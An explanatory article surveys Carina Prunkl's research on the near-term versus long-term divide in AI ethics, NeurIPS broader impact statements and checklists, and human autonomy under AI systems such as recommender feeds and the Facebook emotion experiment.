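# Carina Prunkl on near-term and long-term AI ethics, human autonomy and AI governance

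## The divide between near-term and long-term AI ethics (2020)

Carina Prunkl is a philosopher who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She studied physics at the Freie Universität Berlin, then earned a master's degree in the philosophy of physics and a doctorate in philosophy at Oxford. Her early papers include *On the equivalence of von Neumann and thermodynamic entropy*. In early 2020 she was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extreme risks and the long-run future. She then moved to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and later became an assistant professor at Utrecht. Her subjects at Utrecht included algorithmic fairness, or whether automated decisions treat people justly, according to Utrecht University's *Dr. Carina Prunkl*. She is now a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and a senior research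 fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI, whose *Institute team* page lists her as linked to a project on children's agency. She was one of two lead writers of the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

In 2020 Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, published a six-page conference paper about a dispute among people who study AI's effects on society. Some worked on harms that AI systems were already causing, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. Others worked on what far more advanced systems might one day do, including existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People had come to call work on present harms "near-term" and work on advanced AI "long-term", and to sort researchers into the same two groups.

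### Two camps and two peace proposals

Baum (2018) gives the fullest early account of the dispute in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calling the two camps presentists and futurists. Futurism goes back to the early days of the field, when I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. After early predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and many came to see talk of human-level AI as bad for their reputations. The dispute sharpened in the 2010s, as deep learning began to work well and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on how machines much smarter than people could threaten human survival. In 2016, Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in The New York Times that such warnings were "a distraction from the very real problems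 with artificial intelligence today". The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum thought the two sides began from different places. Many futurists begin with the ethical view that all lives count equally, including future lives, which could vastly outnumber present ones. They then ask which technologies could change the course of civilisation, and conclude that AI could. Presentists begin with existing AI systems and ask how they affect people. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes racial bias in criminal sentencing an outrage also leads some futurists to pass over it, because its effects may be small beside those of a technology that could end or remake civilisation.

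Baum proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society, whether they care about this decade or the next century. Societalists of both sorts could spread a norm of caring about social effects, do technical safety research that applies to any AI, and build up expertise in government. This is sensible, but the old disagreement continues within the new faction, where Baum accepted it as normal politics. A presentist might also dislike his tactics, since he recommended leading with near-term issues because it is easier to persuade people to care about them, and hoped that some of those people would later become futurists.

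A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) published a two-page comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, arguing that each camp had selfish reasons to read the other. Policies and collaborations that begin over today's issues could affect later outcomes, so people with long-term worries should attend to them. People with short-term worries could use the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning. Both proposals keep the division between the camps and ask them to cooperate.

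### What Prunkl and Whittlestone argued

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, asked whether the two camps had been drawn correctly. They collected definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" from five publications and sorted them by the criteria they used, which were inconsistent. In a career guide to AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when their effects are felt, as those "society is grappling with today", but long-term issues by the technology, as those that arise when AI is much more advanced. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh defined near-term challenges by how well people understand them, as having "fairly clear players and parameters". Edward Parson and colleagues defined the long term by how bad the outcomes could be, tying it to "the existential risks of extreme AI advances".

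Each term stood for a cluster of characteristics. "Near-term" roughly meant issues that were present or imminent, came from existing systems, could be of any severity, and had mostly immediate consequences. "Long-term" meant issues that were far in the future, came from large advances in AI, and had severe and very lasting consequences. Prunkl and Whittlestone saw two problems with organising a field this way. Research that fits neither cluster gets overlooked, and people who identify with one cluster misread those who identify with the other.

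Their example of misreading is a 2016 exchange. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, tried to rebut Bostrom by polling fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 respondents chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts saw no threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Russell had answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. They added that the same numbers would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

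Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think he and Etzioni really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk already, which seems right. The exchange is weaker evidence that talk of two camps caused Etzioni's mistake, since he could have confused a distant danger with no danger without having heard such talk. Prunkl and Whittlestone say only that it "may" lead people into such assumptions.

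In place of the two clusters they proposed four dimensions, each a sliding scale:

- Capabilities: does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future?
- Certainty: does it stick to effects that people understand fairly well, or take in speculative ones?
- Extremity: does it cover effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

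Only capabilities and impacts are readings of the word "term", since both involve looking ahead. Certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for choosing one problem over another. Someone may work on advanced AI because the stakes look highest there (the Future of Humanity Institute stated a focus on extreme risks in its research agenda). Someone else may stay with current systems because their problems are concrete enough to work on, which was Ng's point about Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that the tension between these motives was "perhaps a central driver" of the divide, since the most extreme possibilities are usually the most speculative.

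Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted the two time-like dimensions, with capabilities running from left to right and impacts from bottom to top. AI Now, a New York institute that studies the social effects of existing systems, sits in the bottom left corner. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, which is interested in the lasting effects of a range of systems, sits along the top. Whittlestone's centre in Cambridge covers much more of the plot. They placed themselves in the upper left, with the medium-to-long-term effects of near-to-medium-term AI, and said they worked there mainly because others had neglected it.

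A plot of this sort shows where people's work falls but not why, so Prunkl and Whittlestone looked at underlying beliefs. Some are normative and concern whether we owe more to people alive now than to people who will live later, or whether the worst off come first. Others are empirical. Someone who expects fast or sudden progress in AI will think preparation urgent, while someone who expects slow progress will think there is time to deal with today's problems first. People also disagree about how much damage a given harm would do, and about whether anyone can forecast or steer the future well enough for early work to help.

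One of their normative examples is weaker than it looks. They wrote that someone who gives priority to the worst off is likely to choose global fairness or social justice, whatever their views on certainty and extremity. But people who die in a catastrophe or live under a permanent tyranny are also very badly off. If a researcher also believes that future people matter as much as present ones, the same principle can lead them to work on existential risk, much as Baum found with equality.

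The paper closes with three recommendations. Researchers should say what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", especially whether they mean capabilities or impacts. They should state the assumptions behind their priorities, and the paper gives Parson and colleagues, who had explained why they chose an intermediate scale, as a model. And they should try to understand why others chose differently, with help from conferences, workshops and journals that make room for these debates.

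### One problem on four scales

Prunkl and Whittlestone asked in passing how injustices from current algorithms might have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality". This question is a good test of their scheme. Suppose lenders and employers use ordinary present-day scoring software that rates members of some groups too low. Those people lose jobs and credit, their children start with less, and the next generation of software learns from records in which those families look like bad risks.

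This problem is near-term in terms of capabilities, because it requires no advance in AI. Its impacts are both near-term and long-term, since the harm starts today and continues for decades. Its certainty is mixed, because the bias in some scoring systems is well documented, but the claim that the resulting inequality will prove irreversible is a conjecture about politics and economics as much as about software. Its extremity depends on how far the practice spreads and whether later governments can undo it, and could range from modest harm, if one city uses a bad lending tool, to very large harm, if the pattern is worldwide and nobody can reverse it. Even the worldwide case would not be an existential risk unless it permanently ruined the prospects of humanity as a whole.

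Under the old vocabulary, this issue is near-term in its technology and long-term in its consequences, so it could easily have ended up with nobody working on it. That is a point in favour of the four dimensions.

The example also reveals a gap. Early in the paper, Prunkl and Whittlestone listed the things that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate, and they separated when an issue arises from how long its consequences last. In the final four, they combined both under "impacts". Lasting inequality arises now and ends late, so it has no single place on that scale. "Long-lasting" is also imprecise. To a sociologist it may mean two generations. To someone moved by Baum's argument about future lives, it means at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, and that person will want to know how a lending algorithm could matter for that long. Prunkl and Whittlestone raised the question but did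 not answer it. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* offers a partial mechanism, in which algorithmic bias, technological unemployment and the growing power of technology companies combine to lock in more extreme inequality than today's. This makes decades of damage plausible but does not explain how the damage could last millions of years.

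### Does the scheme hold up?

Prunkl and Whittlestone granted that the dimensions "are not entirely independent", since anyone drawn to very large effects may have to accept speculation. The dimensions are linked in other ways too, because effects further in the future are harder to foresee and very advanced systems are harder to study than ones already in use. If the four dimensions moved together closely enough in practice, "near-term" and "long-term" would summarize people's positions well, and the new vocabulary would add little.

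Whether they do is an empirical question, and the paper has no data on it beyond its five sources of definitions. It does give counterexamples, including its authors' own research. These are enough to prove that the old distinction misses some cases, but not to show how often. To find that out, someone would have to ask a good sample of researchers to place themselves on all four scales.

Early reception was warm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, wrote in its *Research summary* (2020) that the paper gave people "concrete language and tools" for talking about one another's work. It also called the divide "artificial", which goes further than Prunkl and Whittlestone did. They thought the disagreements were often quite fundamental and that people had labelled them badly. The institute also mistakenly changed one of the paper's long-term examples from "race dynamics",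 which in this literature usually means competition between AI developers, to "race relations".

The most substantial follow-up is *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), a friendly extension that Prunkl and Whittlestone commented on in draft. Stix and Maas accepted the four dimensions and added further sources of disagreement, including how much today's problems affect society's later vulnerability and how much anyone can do now to shape policy that will still matter once the technology has changed. Their most useful addition concerns how researchers interpret evidence. When a present-day system fails oddly, one researcher may see a small-scale preview of what could go wrong with advanced AI, while another sees a bug in a particular program. They can agree on every fact about the failure and still disagree about certainty.

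Stix and Maas were also more impatient. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without settling their reasons for it. Such agreements suit cases where the theoretical dispute looks too hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is regulation of tools that let authorities covertly steer what citizens see and think. It can be supported both by people worried about surveillance today and by people worried that some future generation will use such tools to fix its values in place forever.

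This conflicts with Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to state the assumptions openly and argue about them. Stix and Maas acknowledged that a hasty agreement on one policy might cut short the conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. They also warned that such agreements can break without notice when circumstances change, and can decline into principles too vague to act on. They accepted these risks because they thought a united community has more influence on policymakers, and they offered three historical sketches as support. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set rules for genetic engineering, and scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, stood together and had influence. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed their chance. Three chosen cases make the idea plausible, but not much more. Such an agreement still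 seems worth seeking for a specific and urgent measure, but open argument looks better for deciding what a field should study over ten years.

There is little sign that any of this reduced the divide. A 2023 profile of Whittlestone in TIME still sorted people who think about AI risk into two camps, one that doubted both the power of AI and the intentions of the companies building it, and another that thought AI would be the most important technology in history and that the companies were acting in good faith. Trust in companies is not one of the four dimensions. Whittlestone told TIME that the two sets of concerns shared many solutions, such as more scrutiny of technology companies, though she admitted that there were sometimes trade-offs. By then she was worried that extreme risks had begun to crowd inequality, disinformation and concentration of power out of British policy discussions.

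Much of the dispute is about who gets scarce attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni had polled, refused to take part in a survey on the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent. He objected that the questions were written from the existential-risk point of view. The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch went further in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), arguing that an apparently neutral focus on humanity's survival draws attention to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers" and away from harms that are immediate but harder to count. Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions of certainty and extremity capture only part of this objection, which is also about how talk of extreme risk affects politics. A researcher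 who follows all three of their recommendations is still open to it. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher distinguished evaluating a particular risk from "the politics of risk". Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions are useful for that evaluation and describe the intellectual part of the divide well, but they hardly address the politics.

Anyone who calls the far end of the capabilities scale "long-term" assumes that much more advanced AI is a long way off, and that assumption could be wrong. Most of the 80 experts Etzioni polled in 2016 would have shared it, and none expected superintelligence within ten years.

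Prunkl and Whittlestone's capabilities scale would still work if advanced AI arrived early, because they defined it by how advanced the systems are and put no dates on it, but the label "long-term" would no longer fit. If AI that outdoes every human expert were a year or two away, someone preparing for it would be working on very advanced capabilities and imminent impacts, which belongs in the bottom right of the plot. The old vocabulary had no word for that corner, and Prunkl and Whittlestone placed no group specifically there. The near end of the scale has moved, since "current systems" in 2026 are very different from those in 2020, so any placement on the plot now needs a year attached. Separating capabilities from impacts matters more the shorter the wait for advanced AI. If the wait is long, Dafoe and Russell's answer to Etzioni still applies: a danger can be worth working on even if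 it is more than 25 years away.

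## Impact statements for AI research papers (2020–2021)

In early 2020, while Prunkl was studying how AI ethics researchers divide up their field, the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) announced that every submitted paper must include an impact statement, a section on the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. NeurIPS is one of the largest AI conferences, an annual meeting for machine learning and neighbouring fields such as neuroscience, statistics and robotics.

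NeurIPS has no legal power over researchers, but it decides which papers it publishes, and researchers badly want to publish there. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference received more than 9,400 full papers in 2020. A condition on submission reaches everyone who submits within months, whatever their country or employer, without legislation. It does not reach companies that keep their research private.

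### The guide to writing a statement

The official instructions were brief. In May 2020 Ashurst, Anderljung, Prunkl and four others published an unofficial supplement, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*. They hoped that practice at assessing impacts would, over time, teach machine learning researchers about technology governance and connect them with policymakers. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman called the guidance "pretty structured" and noted that most of the good examples cite other work.

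Suppose a team is writing an impact statement for a method that shrinks image-recognition models so that they run on a ten-dollar camera instead of in a data centre. The method saves electricity and is good for privacy, since the pictures never have to leave the camera. But it also makes covert face recognition affordable for a landlord or a small police force. And it might lose little accuracy on average but a lot on kinds of faces that were rare in the training data.

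The team can check that last possibility by measuring errors for each group before and after shrinking. It knows much less about who will buy the cameras or what the law will allow. A useful statement would therefore report the error rates and cite other people's research on surveillance, rather than just say that the method, like any technology, could be misused.

Suppose a second team proves a theorem about how small a neural network can be made. NeurIPS let authors write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or so general that they foresaw no particular application. This is reasonable for any single theorem, but the camera may depend on a dozen of them. If all their authors opt out, the first people to think about surveillance will be the ones building the camera.

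### What Prunkl and her co-authors expected

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and four other colleagues compared the requirement with three older practices. Institutional review boards approve research on human subjects before it begins. Public funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, ask grant applicants about the wider effects of their projects. Some computer science conferences, mainly in networking and security, judge the ethics of studies that use people's data.

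| | Research covered | Impacts considered | Good or bad | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | All but very theoretical work | The research and its later uses | Both | After the research |
| Review boards | Human subjects | The research itself | Both | Before |
| Networking and security conferences | Varies | The research itself | Both | After |
| Funders | All | The research and its later uses | Mainly good | Before |

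NeurIPS had given its authors the broadest task on the list, and even the narrower tasks in older practices had proved difficult. Studies have found that review boards' verdicts differ widely, even though a board only has to consider harm to participants. In 2015 a networking conference accepted a paper whose authors had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debate, the committee published it with a note about the ethical problem, because the field had not yet agreed on a norm.

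The closest precedent was a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list any environmental, health, societal or ethical risks of their work. Very few mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

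Prunkl and colleagues still saw possible benefits. Researchers know their own methods well, so they may spot uses and technical flaws before regulators do, which would give everyone more time to respond. Writing statements regularly might, over time, lead researchers to choose projects with society in mind. A large collection of statements would also show policymakers where the field agrees about risks.

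They also listed many ways it could go wrong. Statements might be vague, biased or too speculative. Asking for a paragraph could suggest that predicting social consequences is easy, when specialists find it hard. They compared this to asking ethicists to write about which concepts of fairness a computer can feasibly implement. Some researchers might come to resent the whole subject, and a statement that left out the main risk might falsely reassure readers. A separate section could also make ethics look like something to add at the end, which is why Britain's research funding body had dropped its own impact section.

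They traced most of these dangers to ordinary causes. Computer scientists have no training in the task, they write papers against deadlines, and nobody had told them exactly what the statements were for or how reviewers would judge them. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to play down risks. (Prunkl was also one of the many co-authors of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims about their systems that outsiders can check.)

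Their suggestions for conferences fall under four headings:

- Transparency: explain the purpose of the statements and how reviewers assess them, and set benchmarks to make verdicts more consistent.
- Guidance: give authors and reviewers instructions, examples and training, and put them in touch with experts in other fields.
- Incentives: make statements part of peer review, involve outside experts, encourage authors to cite good statements, and award prizes.
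- Deliberation: collect data and feedback, debate in public whether the requirement is worth keeping, and look for ways to protect authors who admit to risks.

They added that a conference should keep such a requirement only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that success was "by no means guaranteed".

### What authors wrote in 2020

Prunkl and colleagues made these predictions with some knowledge of the first round, since they finished their draft afterwards, in February 2021. They knew that referees had complained about the quality of the statements, and that NeurIPS had sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejecting four and accepting seven on condition that the authors made changes.

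The best evidence on the statements themselves comes from *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), which collected them from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of papers opted out, but the share was 25% in theory, 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, as Ashurst, Hine and colleagues admitted, but it agrees with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading a sample of 300 statements, in which some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or said there were none. Bias came up in 24% of that sample, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labour in 6%.

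Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted to NeurIPS. The vast majority of the submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without outside help. More than 75% believed reviewers had ignored it. When asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples. The respondents were volunteers recruited online and may not be typical, but their answers match the causes Prunkl and colleagues listed.

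The evidence largely supports the worries about quality and incentives, but there is less evidence for the benefits. Ashurst and colleagues saw a sign of reflection in the 90% of papers that included a real statement, but the statements were compulsory. A better sign is that 75% of theory papers included one although their authors could have opted out. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, so OpenAI might well have published the analysis without the requirement. Ashurst and colleagues found no evidence that statements had led anyone to anticipate a harm sooner or act on it, though such effects would be hard to see in the statements themselves. Their study was also not a fully independent test, because Ashurst had co-written Prunkl's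 article and her team used the article's list of benefits and risks.

The statements also show confusion about what the rule meant. Some authors discussed only effects on their own technical field. Others considered only immediate effects, such as those within six months, even though NeurIPS had asked about future consequences. Prunkl and Whittlestone had found similar confusion in the near-term/long-term distinction.

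### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 programme, wrote that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors instead had to fill in a checklist on good research practice, which included a question about negative societal impacts, and could discuss those impacts wherever they liked. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, but the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room.

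Many authors stopped writing statements. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 32.9%. The search could miss discussions that used different wording, but they read a dozen of the papers it had not flagged and found no discussion in them. Of the 231 statements they then read closely, only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2% had put one into practice.

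Ethics review grew in the same year. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, reported that the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight. Liu and colleagues wrote that such rejections had been impossible in 2020, but Prunkl and colleagues counted four that year. The 2020 rule may only have barred rejecting a paper because of its impact statement.

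Ethics review at NeurIPS was highly inconsistent, as Prunkl and colleagues had feared. As part of a wider experiment, the conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem. Ethics reviewers also found that the checklist did not tell them enough, and Bengio and colleagues admitted that separate sections on negative impacts had made the job easier before NeurIPS dropped them.

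The 2021 arrangement has lasted. The conference's 2026 handbook requires the checklist but no separate impact section, and the whole discussion has to fit within nine pages (NeurIPS, 2026). According to a copy of the NeurIPS guidelines, the organisers reject papers without a checklist unread. The conference also has a code of ethics, which covers issues including surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage, and bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Reviewers can still send papers to ethics reviewers, and the chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. However, the checklist question covered only negative impacts in 2021 and had been widened to include positive ones by 2025, which makes it easier to focus on the positive.

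Other venues adopted different policies. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that the computer vision conference CVPR "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language technology, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one and expects authors to discuss societal impacts in the paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required an impact statement in early 2024. Four years after the guide that Prunkl co-wrote came out, ACM IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces, still referred authors to it.

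NeurIPS has taken up much of the advice on guidance and transparency. In 2021 it published ethics guidelines telling authors to describe risks as well as benefits and to consider how to reduce those risks (NeurIPS, 2021), and by 2023 it also had guidelines for ethics reviewers. It brought in outside experts and published figures on its own disagreements. In 2024 it tried out a language model that checked authors' checklist answers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant*, 2024). The model usually made four to six specific points per question, and some authors improved their papers, but 20 of the 52 who described problems said it was inaccurate. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Prunkl's article, since the 2021 chairs credited an author survey, a workshop and conversations with many researchers.

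NeurIPS did less about incentives. It tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about harms, but it does not seem to have adopted prizes or encouraged authors to cite good statements. A discussion of harms also now competes with technical results for space, unlike in 2020.

### Boilerplate

The most common complaint about impact statements is that authors write empty phrases to satisfy the rule. One of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents predicted in 2020 that the statements would become "pro forma with time", because people could copy from earlier papers. Hullman reports that ICML gave authors a ready-made statement that their work had many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

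Recent NeurIPS checklists contain similar answers, at least in theoretical work, though the three examples here cannot show how common they are. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies the kind of model behind many image generators, answers that it discusses societal impacts, then explains that there are no concerns because the work is mostly theoretical. *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step* (2026) answers "N/A" and offers to add a discussion "if required by venue policy". *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives a slightly better answer, reporting no known direct path from the quantity it studies to a particular benefit or harm.

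Prunkl and colleagues had already warned that very prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate and that too little could produce poor statements. They proposed letting the research community work out how much to prescribe, and giving authors reasons to take the task seriously. Ashurst and colleagues added that one year with little guidance was too short a trial. Both replies are fair, but they defend a requirement with proper incentives, which NeurIPS never really tried, so they are a weak defence of the present checklist.

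Hullman proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related work section and cite existing criticism instead of inventing their own. This extends Prunkl's advice on citation and uses a skill researchers already have. A reader replied that authors would cite whatever critical paper they could find at the deadline, so the statements would still be boilerplate, with citations added. The same reader suggested dropping the requirement for a random half of papers and checking a year later whether their effects were any worse. That would be better evidence than counting words, though a year is short for the harms the statements are meant to anticipate, and someone would have to decide how to measure them.

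## What human autonomy is and how AI can affect it (2022–2024)

Researchers were asked to predict harms to society in their impact statements. Policymakers often name a loss of human autonomy as one such harm, and Prunkl's next project was to work out what they mean by it. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, a short article she published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, begins with the confusion over what autonomy means. The European Commission's expert group on AI made respect for autonomy the first of its four principles, and took it to rule out "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". A European ethics advisory group wanted "control over and knowledge about autonomous systems". Others wanted to protect "human decision-making power". The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics leaves autonomy undefined.

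These aims need different policies. A ban on fraudulent political advertising would not help a passenger in a driverless car who wants to take over the steering. Prunkl later added that people who use one word for several concerns are likely to talk past each other, much as she and Whittlestone had found with "near-term" and "long-term". European regulations still use the word "autonomy" without an agreed definition, according to *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025).

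### Authenticity and agency

Prunkl defines human autonomy as a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in a relevant sense her own. She takes this definition from the philosopher John Christman, among others, and finds two requirements in it. The internal requirement, authenticity, is that a person's beliefs and values are her own and do not come from manipulation or distortion. A voter whose news feed has deceived her about the candidates lacks authenticity. The external requirement, agency, is that a person has the freedoms and options to act on her beliefs and values. Even a well-informed voter lacks agency if a faulty program has deleted her name from the electoral register.

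The two requirements closely match what the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie calls self-governance and self-determination. Mackenzie's account has a third dimension, self-authorisation, which means seeing yourself as entitled to run your own life and answerable for how you do it. Prunkl mentions that a "computer knows best" attitude in medicine could weaken self-authorisation, but she does not develop the point.

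Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire authentic. On procedural accounts, it depends on how the person relates to the desire, whatever its content. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin held that she must reflect on her motives and identify with them. Christman held that the desire must be one she would not feel alienated from if she reflected on it critically, in light of her own history. Substantive accounts also limit what she can autonomously want, or require her to have some self-respect. Someone who sincerely wants to be enslaved might be autonomous on a procedural account, but not on some substantive ones. Prunkl relies mostly on Christman, so the user's own point of view matters a lot in what follows.

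The 2022 article lists seven ways in which AI could do damage:

| Dimension | Risk | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Manipulation | Recommendation systems exploit weaknesses in people's decision-making |
| Authenticity | Adaptive preference formation | People come to want what an algorithm has preselected |
| Authenticity | Deception and adaptive belief formation | Social media algorithms amplify conspiracy theories |
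| Agency | Loss of opportunities | Racially biased software keeps people from getting health care |
| Agency | Loss of freedom | Governments use AI for mass surveillance |
| Agency | Loss of competence | People routinely hand over medical or financial decisions and lose the ability to make them |
| Agency | Paternalism | A health app interferes with people for their own good |

Loss of competence fits awkwardly under agency. In a longer article in 2024, Prunkl placed rational thought, self-reflection and self-control in the internal dimension, alongside authenticity. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, treat competence and authenticity as the two main conditions of self-government. The classification matters for policy, because giving people more options does not help someone who can no longer judge between them. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes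 up the later evidence on lost skills.)

Prunkl turned the two dimensions into two questions for policymakers. The first is whether using a given AI system distorts people's beliefs, motivations or decisions in an unwarranted way. The second is whether it limits basic liberties or opportunities, or stops people from carrying out decisions that matter to their lives. Answering the first requires deciding which outside influences are acceptable, and answering the second requires deciding which freedoms are essential and how to trade them off against each other. The questions help regulators identify what to debate, but leave most of that debate unresolved because people can still disagree about what counts as "unwarranted" or "basic".

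### The fox and the recommender system

The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preference formation with the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. Elster thought preferences formed this way were not autonomous, though others disagree. Feminist philosophers have applied the idea to people who live under oppressive norms and come to embrace them.

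In the 2024 article Prunkl applies it to recommender systems, which predict what each user will like and filter out the rest. Nobody could search all of Spotify or Netflix unaided, so some adaptation seems unavoidable. She asks when such adaptation undermines autonomy. She cites Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), who found that an algorithm's recommendations significantly influenced how people rated videos, though a changed rating does not establish a lasting change in taste.

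Prunkl gives the example of a member of an ethnic minority in the United States whose feeds and search results constantly present white American culture as the norm. No single song or advertisement does this person much harm, but over time she may feel alienated, or change what she likes and how she sees herself.

Suppose she says that she is happy with her tastes. On a simple procedural account, that might be enough for autonomy. But Christman also requires that nothing distorts her reflection, and Prunkl argues that the recommender system does distort it, because users usually cannot change the pattern of recommendations or see what the system has left out. On a substantive account, the problem is instead that the options themselves are morally inadequate.

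This argument is persuasive for the example, but it may also condemn harmless filtering. Every feed leaves things out, as does every bookshop and every upbringing. Someone who discovers jazz through a streaming service also never saw the music it filtered out. We could distinguish the cases by asking what each person would think after seeing the missing options. The jazz fan would probably still choose jazz, while the woman in Prunkl's example might well change her mind. Prunkl does not propose this test, but it is in the spirit of Christman's, and a platform could act on it by letting users see and adjust the filter.

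### Tools and agents

The 2024 article also distinguishes AI systems that serve as tools, where people have chosen both the ends and the methods, from AI systems that act as agents and find their own means to a goal. Prunkl's example of a tool is a Facebook experiment in which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread through a social network without face-to-face contact. For one week in January 2012, they altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out when the user loaded the feed. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

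The researchers then counted the emotional words in the participants' own posts. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.02, which means that the group averages differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, a tenth of what is conventionally considered a small effect.

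The participants did not know about the experiment, but the paper counted their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and letting people opt out, though as a private company it did not have to follow the federal rules on human research.

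Prunkl counts this as manipulation because the influence was covert, changed people's behaviour and exploited a vulnerability, in this case empathy. That seems right, but the 2022 article also presents the experiment as a sign that AI could seriously interfere with autonomy on a large scale, and it is weak evidence for that. Very few people's values can have stopped being their own because of a change of one word in a thousand. What the researchers did wrong was to experiment on people without asking them, and that would have been wrong even if the experiment had had no effect.

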